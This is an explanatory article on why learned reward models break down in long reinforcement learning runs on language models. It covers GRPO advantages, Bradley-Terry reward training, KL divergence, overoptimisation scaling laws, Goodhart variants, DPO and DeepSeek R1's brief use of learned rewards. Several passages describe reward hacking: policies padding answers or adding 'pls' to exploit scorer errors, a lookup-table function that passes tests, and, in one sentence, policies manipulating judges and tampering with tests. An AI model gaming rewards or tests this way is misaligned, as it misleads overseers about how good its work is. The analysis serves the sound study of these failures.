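# Why learned reward models break down in long reinforcement learning runs on tasks that cannot be checked automatically

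## How a learned reward is built and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models on tasks that no program can mark right or wrong, such as drafting a letter or proposing an experiment. The training method, reinforcement learning, shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. This improves the responses at first, but if the run goes on long enough, the scores usually keep rising while the responses get worse, because the language model has learned to produce the kinds of response that the reward model overrates. This failure limits how far developers can take reinforcement learning on such tasks, and researchers disagree about how to fix it.

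Reinforcement learning comes late in training a language model. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training that follows into three kinds. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning moves its style towards what people like, typically with a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on problems whose answers a program can check.

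### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats this until the response is complete, so one prompt can yield many different responses. Reinforcement learning treats this distribution over responses as a *policy* and changes it in a loop. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, and a program or a reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the loop repeats with the updated policy.

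"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the comparison is with the other responses to the same prompt. *APR* (2026), a paper on redundant reasoning in language models, calls GRPO "the currently mainstream method". For each response the algorithm computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

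Suppose the policy writes four responses to someone who wants advice on asking for a pay rise, and a reward model scores them 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| B | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

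The update makes A much more probable and B slightly more probable, and it makes C and D less probable by the same amounts. In the basic version, every token receives the advantage of the whole response, so the update reinforces a clumsy sentence in A along with the good ones. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to learning.

The algorithm limits sudden changes to the policy in two ways. It compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability before the update, and gives no further credit for changing that probability once the ratio passes a set limit. It also subtracts a penalty based on how far the policy is from a reference copy of the model.

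The update would have promoted the worst of the four responses just as strongly if the reward model had mistakenly given it the 1.7. Dividing by the standard deviation can make such errors matter more. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 ends up with much the same advantages as a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. That is often reasonable when a score only records pass or fail. When the scores are graded guesses at quality, a gap of 0.05 may only be the reward model's error, yet after the division it affects the update as much as a real difference. The paper multiplies by a fixed factor instead of dividing, and finds faster improvement and higher peak rewards. These gains are measured by the reward itself, which is a weaker result than showing that the responses improved.

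*OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias in the original objective. That bias can favour longer responses, so the reward model is not always the cause when responses grow longer during a run.

### Tasks with and without an automatic check

For some tasks, a short program can supply the score. In Lambert's example, the policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box, and a rule gives a reward of 1 if that answer is 77. For code, the program runs the submitted function against tests. A Fibonacci function, for example, must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Proof-checking software can score formal proofs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek's reasoning models with checks on final answers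 and code, and deliberately did not use learned rewards for that part of the work.

A program cannot check an explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, by matching it to a reference answer, because there are many ways to write a clear, accurate and complete explanation. Essays have the same problem. The outcome that would show advice was good may come years later or never, and the worth of a research proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run. Often a program can check only part of a task. For example, it can count the words of an essay or confirm that it is in French, but it cannot tell whether the argument holds.

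Automatic checks can also accept wrong answers. A "Fibonacci" function that only returns the stored values 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs would pass. But a developer who notices this can add a fourth test, and the check applies the same explicit rule to every submission. A learned reward's errors are harder to deal with because nobody wrote them or has a list of them.

### Why people cannot score every response

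On tasks that no program can mark, people cannot take over the marking, because modern training produces too many responses. Guo and colleagues describe the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained entirely with automatic checks. Each of the run's 10,400 steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses, which makes about 5.3 million in total. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run and up to 65,536 towards the end. At one minute per response, the marking would take one person about 89,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, and a minute is far too short to read a response near those limits. Training would also have to pause until the marking was done.

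An older project shows how many judgments people can realistically provide. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 human judgments on pairs of very short summaries, under about 48 tokens each, which took thousands of hours of labelling. About 80 contractors did the work, according to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. A reward model then scored a million summaries during reinforcement learning, roughly 15 for every human judgment.

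### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The procedure used by Stiennon and colleagues is still standard. A labeller reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. Choosing between two texts is probably easier to do consistently than giving each a mark out of ten, but labellers still agreed with one another on only 72% of the training comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

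The reward model begins as a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect that number with the labellers' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person would prefer. If one scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance rises to 73%.

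Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen summary 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below, in which case the correction is larger. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the network learns whichever features of a text correlate with being chosen, including some that are what people mean by quality and others that only tend to accompany it.

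Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad on its own. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. *DeepSeekMath* points out that GRPO suits reward models for a related reason. GRPO subtracts the mean score of a group of responses to the same question, and the reward model is also trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

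Language models can also supply the comparisons. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues had an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of responses four times. They randomised the order of the two responses because language models tend to favour a response because of its position. They kept only pairs with a clear margin, made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, and ended up with 66,000 pairs. This method is much cheaper than hiring labellers, but the reward model learns to predict another model's verdicts and can inherit its blind spots. Some other reward models are language models that give their verdicts in words, sometimes using a written rubric, but a network with a single numerical output remains the most common form.

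The comparisons cover a finite set of responses no matter who supplies them, and most of those responses come from models that existed before the run began. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that as the policy changes, the reward model must extrapolate to responses increasingly unlike those in its training data. Researchers therefore want to know how much a policy has changed during training.

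### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, it uses the natural logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the trained policy's responses, measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy gives two possible responses equal probability and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

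Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Their two final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. In a separate experiment that varied the weight of the penalty, one policy reached a divergence of about 250 nats.

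There is a way to optimise against a reward model without any training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The network does not change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the unselected ones, and the divergence between the two has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

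With best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512. Even n = 60,000, a value tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), gives only about 10. The method is useful for testing a reward model because it needs no training run and the experimenter can set the optimization pressure exactly.

KL divergence works well as a measure within one method, but poorly for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing the score, and a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding little KL.

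### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

OpenAI's account of the summarisation project describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", so the score that training maximises is called the *proxy reward*. To track true quality during training, an experimenter needs a better measure that training does not optimise, called the *gold reward*. Human judgment would be the natural choice, but plotting quality across many runs takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the gold score at any point. The gold model has errors of its own, so these experiments measure how far a policy strays from a model of human preferences, which may differ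 from how far it strays from what people actually prefer.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Lambert says the true objective has to "get better, then get worse". He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can earn high proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen, because it has learned to raise the proxy reward rather than true quality.

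*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in ways the designers would not endorse. Lambert's examples include writing long, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeating rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

Overoptimisation and reward hacking are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Overoptimisation is a relation between two curves over the course of a run, learned reward and actual quality, so detecting it requires a gold reward or human ratings. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and a reader can sometimes spot it in a single response. Either can occur without the other. A policy may start padding its answers early in a run while its advice is still improving by enough to outweigh the padding. The lookup-table Fibonacci function is an example of reward hacking with no reward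 model in the system. Quality could also in principle decline through many small misjudgments, none of which anyone would call a trick. A developer who spots the padding and adds a length penalty has removed one hack, but still has to measure quality separately to learn whether it has stopped falling.

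## Why the score keeps rising after quality starts to fall

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, including one from a 28-year-old man who asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. Their starting model summarised his post adequately, apart from the word "gymnaste", and moderate training against a reward model produced a tidier summary. A version trained much harder against the reward model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then mentioned the harm to his fitness and ended with a profane plea for a change of policy.

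Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries by this overoptimised policy. The posts cover topics such as a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a year without work, yet every summary contains three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls". Each summary still conveys the rough gist of its post.

The pleading may come from an error that showed up in a separate test. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the one behind the overoptimised policy, scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Many other posts in the dataset do ask for advice, so a closing question often belongs in the summary. The reward model had apparently learned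 to reward the question without learning when it fits.

Labellers also rated summaries from policies at different stages of optimisation. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less while the reward model's scores kept rising, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### How training finds the errors

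Training makes a high-scoring response more probable whether the score comes from quality or from the reward model's error. This does little harm early in a run, because the responses resemble those in the comparison data used to train the reward model, so most of the difference between a high score and a low one reflects a real difference in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that as optimisation continues, the policy moves towards responses that were rare in that data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

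Real improvements also get harder to find once the policy has made the easy ones, whereas raising the score by adding another "pls" stays easy. If the reward model stays fixed, an error in it that raises the score at one step still raises it a thousand steps later. A developer who watches only the score cannot tell when the gains stop coming from better outputs and start coming from the reward model's errors.

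Not every imperfect reward model fails this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n selection with it can never make quality decline. The same paper reports that Khalaf and colleagues, who analysed methods that select among outputs without training, found conditions under which quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours, which has to be determined by experiment.

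### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen quality rise and then fall before Gao and colleagues measured the pattern carefully. They used their 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The policy's task was to answer a broad range of written instructions.

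One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n sampling selected as n grew, when a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored the answers.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
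| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer. The sponge was presumably still among the candidates at n = 30 and beyond, but the proxy gave wrong answers higher scores. The last row also shows a flaw in the gold model, which rates the pothole slightly above the sponge. Scores for a single prompt jump about in this way. Averages over many prompts follow smooth curves, and Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method:

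best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the average gold reward minus the starting policy's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to each method's data separately. Roughly, a is the rate at which quality improves with distance, and b is the rate at which that improvement shrinks.

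To find where quality peaks in reinforcement learning, set the slope of the second formula to zero:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that distance, the bracketed term in the formula equals b, so the peak reward is b × d. With the invented values a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = exp(1.67) = 5.3, where the reward is 1.59.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
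| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.41 |
| 5.3 | 28 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.65 |
| 14.4 | 207 | 0.00 |

In this example, the policy is no better at 64 nats than at 9, and by 207 nats it has lost all its gains. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping a little early or late makes little difference to quality. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance.

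Gao and colleagues arrived at both formulas by trying different forms, so the only evidence for them is how well they fit the data. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The proxy scores rise roughly in a straight line with d, but a straight line does not predict them well.

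Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score than at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but then peaks at a higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated the two methods' summaries as similar in quality at a given average reward.

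### What moves the peak

A larger reward model postpones the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as parameter count grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because b appears in an exponent. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 28 nats to 81 and raises the peak reward from 1.59 to 2.26.

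More comparisons help too, though their effect on a and b is less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is surprising because a stronger policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. However, two sizes, both small by current standards, are weak evidence about the models that developers train now. The study also found that a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence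 and worked much like stopping early.

These experiments may understate the problem. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, which the gold score cannot reveal. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but they saw similar curves in a second setting, in which models answered questions with the help of web pages.

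### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms behind it. Only some of them can make quality fall.

The regressional effect arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Similarly, the response with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be inflated by error.

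Gao and colleagues work out the size of this effect in the simplest case. Suppose the score is true quality plus noise, where the two are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Then

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a response that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score overstates quality by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second, but expected quality still rises with the score because the fraction is always positive. Independent Gaussian noise can therefore explain disappointing gains but not a decline. Since the gold scores did decline in the experiments, something else must have caused the decline.

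One possible cause is heavy-tailed noise in the score, meaning that huge errors turn up now and then. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector that keeps only responses scoring above a rising threshold. If the noise is light-tailed, so that very large errors are extremely rare, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit. If the noise is heavy-tailed, almost all the highest-scoring responses have huge errors and ordinary quality, so average quality falls back to its level before selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the true goal. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from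 a strong one, where it does harm.

Heavy-tailed noise does not look like the main explanation. Kwa and colleagues had one open reward model score 16,000 responses from an ordinary chat model and found a roughly normal distribution, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores on random text were less clear for the same model and looked normal for another. If the noise is independent of quality, keeping only the responses that score above a threshold cannot lower average quality, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass. Yet the gymnastics summary was far worse than the one the untrained policy wrote, and a result like that requires the error to depend on the kind of response.

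In the extremal effect, optimisation moves the policy outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Among ordinary candidates for a basketball team, taller is better, but someone far taller than any of them might have trouble running. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, so a policy trained against it keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* notes that this effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

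Gao and colleagues expect the extremal effect to be mainly responsible for the b term and link the regressional effect to a. If they are right, a larger reward model has a smaller b because it extrapolates better, and retraining on fresh responses can reduce the losses from b but not the regressional losses. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by separating the two kinds of error.

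In the causal effect, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, even though lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like the regressional effect in their data, because it wastes optimisation but does not necessarily do harm.

The adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. That warning is now relevant; in their survey, Wang and colleagues list manipulating the judge and tampering with tests as forms of reward hacking, and they expect such behaviour to become more common as policies become more capable.

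### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no simple law for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. K is the KL budget (the furthest the policy may move from its starting point, in nats), and M is the number of comparisons.

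They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards and records which of each pair is better. A policy may use these records in any way at all, provided it stays within K nats of a starting policy that has no information about the rewards. Its expected gain over the average response then satisfies

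gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways, and the smaller bound applies.

The bound from K rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. Under the starting policy that excess is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

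gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K). The same square root appears in the formulas of Gao and colleagues, where quality initially grows in proportion to d.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The records contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only the average reward in expectation. At best, then, the policy picks the best of about 2pM responses. The expected maximum of N independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), so the expected gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The extra 1 in the exact formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response.

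Extra data therefore raises the limit on the gain only slightly. For σ = 1, p = 0.01 and K large enough not to affect the limit, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26. With 100,000 comparisons the limit is 3.90, about a fifth higher. Doubling the original limit would take about 82 billion comparisons.

The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons. In this example, the limit stops rising at K = 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons and at 7.6 nats with 100,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The recommendation does not give a number of nats at which to stop a particular run, because in practice nobody knows p, which is a stylised measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. Reinforcement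 learning also uses up KL in ways that do not affect the reward.

This upper bound is fairly tight. Aouad and colleagues describe a way to nearly reach it by collecting about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, and using the resulting ranking. The gain then has the same form as the bound, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). When the budgets are large, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same holds when the comparisons are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

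They then tested the dependence on M with a larger version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They applied best-of-n with each trained proxy to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

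With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve explains 97% to 99% for the larger proxies, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels are wrong. This is convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explains 99.0% with error-free labels and fits slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fits better.

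The true rewards in the experiment were not quite normally distributed, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not exactly met. But best-of-8,192 corresponds to only 8 nats, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy by reinforcement learning. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted a fixed pool of responses, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. It is still unknown whether the law holds for long training runs or for human preferences.

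The limit levels off as K grows, whereas the curves Gao and colleagues measured turn down. The two are consistent because the limit applies to the best policy within a budget, and that policy need not use the whole budget. If 5 nats is the best distance, a policy with a budget of 50 can stay at 5. But training moves a policy wherever the proxy reward is higher, even if that takes it past 5 nats.

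The proxy in the proof also differs from a trained reward model in how it scores unfamiliar responses. It scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons carry no information about it. Maximising this proxy is safe because any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. A trained reward model instead gives an unfamiliar response whatever score its learned features imply, which may be far above average. Once a policy has made all the gains that the comparisons support, it can still raise its score by moving to unfamiliar responses that the model scores too highly, and true quality falls.

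Aouad and colleagues also fit their law only to the peak for each proxy, so a later decline does not affect the fit. They locate the peak with the gold reward, which a developer working on a real task cannot consult at every step.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Removing the separate reward network does not by itself avoid the trouble. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. The policy still defines a reward, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference model.

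In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven limits on how far the policy could move from the starting model. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the human-written one. With all three methods, the share judged better rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model increased. Under loose limits, the largest models usually peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

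Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Its error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

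Rafailov and colleagues say the decline happens because many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data consist of two comparisons between the first and the second, one won by each. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats those two alike. A policy can do this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving nearly all the probability to the third response, which no labeller has seen, and splitting the rest equally between the first two. Both policies have the same loss, so minimizing it does not favour the sensible one. Real prompts have far more possible responses than any dataset covers.

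They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences of actions. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

In the language model runs, how accurately a policy's implicit reward predicted preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, after controlling for model size. Training loss predicted summary quality no better.

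## The case for keeping learned rewards out of long training runs

A developer who expects the policy to find the errors in any fixed reward model can avoid training against one for long. DeepSeek took this approach with its R1 models. For mathematics, coding and logic, Guo and colleagues used no neural reward models to score either final answers or individual reasoning steps. They had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline. For tasks with no reliable reward signal, they trained the model to imitate human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

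### Why long runs need a durable reward

The argument is most persuasive for reasoning, where much of the benefit comes from long training runs. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Performance jumped at about step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues allowed longer responses. The word "wait", which often marks where the model reconsiders its work, became common only after step 8,000. A developer who stopped at step 2,000 to be safe would have missed these changes.

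Such a run also moves the policy far from its starting point. DeepSeek's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality under a learned reward peaked at a certain distance from the start and then fell. A learned reward is safe in a long run only if the run stops before that peak, and a developer needs a gold reward to find the peak. If a rule can already mark the answers, the developer has little reason to take the risk.

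### How R1 used learned rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on reasoning, and the model was weak at writing and open-domain questions. The company therefore built R1 in several stages, with three intermediate models called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table shows their ratings on the competitive programming site Codeforces and their results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer to an open-ended request with another model's.

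| Model | Main training at this stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.7 | 53.6 | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand worked examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 55.8 | 73.2 | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 1,746 |
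| R1 | 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, the last 400 including learned rewards | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2,029 |

In those last 400 steps, reasoning prompts still received rule-based rewards, while general prompts received a score from one of two reward models. The helpfulness model, trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the answer. Guo and colleagues stopped at 400 steps because they found that more training with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

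The model learned tasks without a reliable signal mostly by imitating examples. About 200,000 of these examples covered work such as writing, translation and factual questions. Another 600,000 covered reasoning, and the developers filtered some of them by having DeepSeek-V3 compare the model's answers with reference answers, then discarding the wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3's judgment is also learned, but filtering a dataset once gives the model far less opportunity to exploit errors in that judgment than thousands of updates would.

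The table suggests that the short exposure to learned rewards helped. Training with automatic checks between Dev1 and Dev2 raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8, while the final stage raised them by 25.5 and 16.7. The final stage also included 1,300 steps without learned rewards and some new instruction data, which may account for part of the gain. The benchmarks may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the pairs of responses using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict much the same kind of verdict as the benchmark records. Even so, the results favour brief use of learned rewards over none, and the Codeforces rating rose during the same stage.

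### DeepSeek's evidence of reward hacking

The supplement to the R1 paper contains one graph of a learned reward failing. Over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward climbs while the policy's success rate on Codeforces problems falls. The axis for that success rate runs only from 0.28 to 0.36, so the drop is at most about eight percentage points.

This is weak evidence for a general policy, because the graph shows only one run against one reward model, trained on another language model's judgments. A reward model trained on human choices has different errors and might fail earlier or later in the run.

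The choice of coding as the measure of quality is a bigger weakness. The reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, to judge helpfulness. The policy may have learned to write answers that the reward model overrated, or it may have become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming. Elsewhere in the supplement, Guo and colleagues describe a reward for keeping to one language, calculated as the proportion of words in the target language. It worked as intended, but scores on a coding benchmark fell slightly. A drop in coding scores can therefore be a side effect of a reward that the policy has not hacked. Human ratings of helpfulness at several points in the run would have shown which explanation was right.

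DeepSeek's conclusion is probably right anyway, because other researchers have measured the decline on the task being trained. Stiennon and colleagues saw it in human ratings of summaries, and Gao and colleagues in gold scores for answers to instructions.

### Errors in automatic checks

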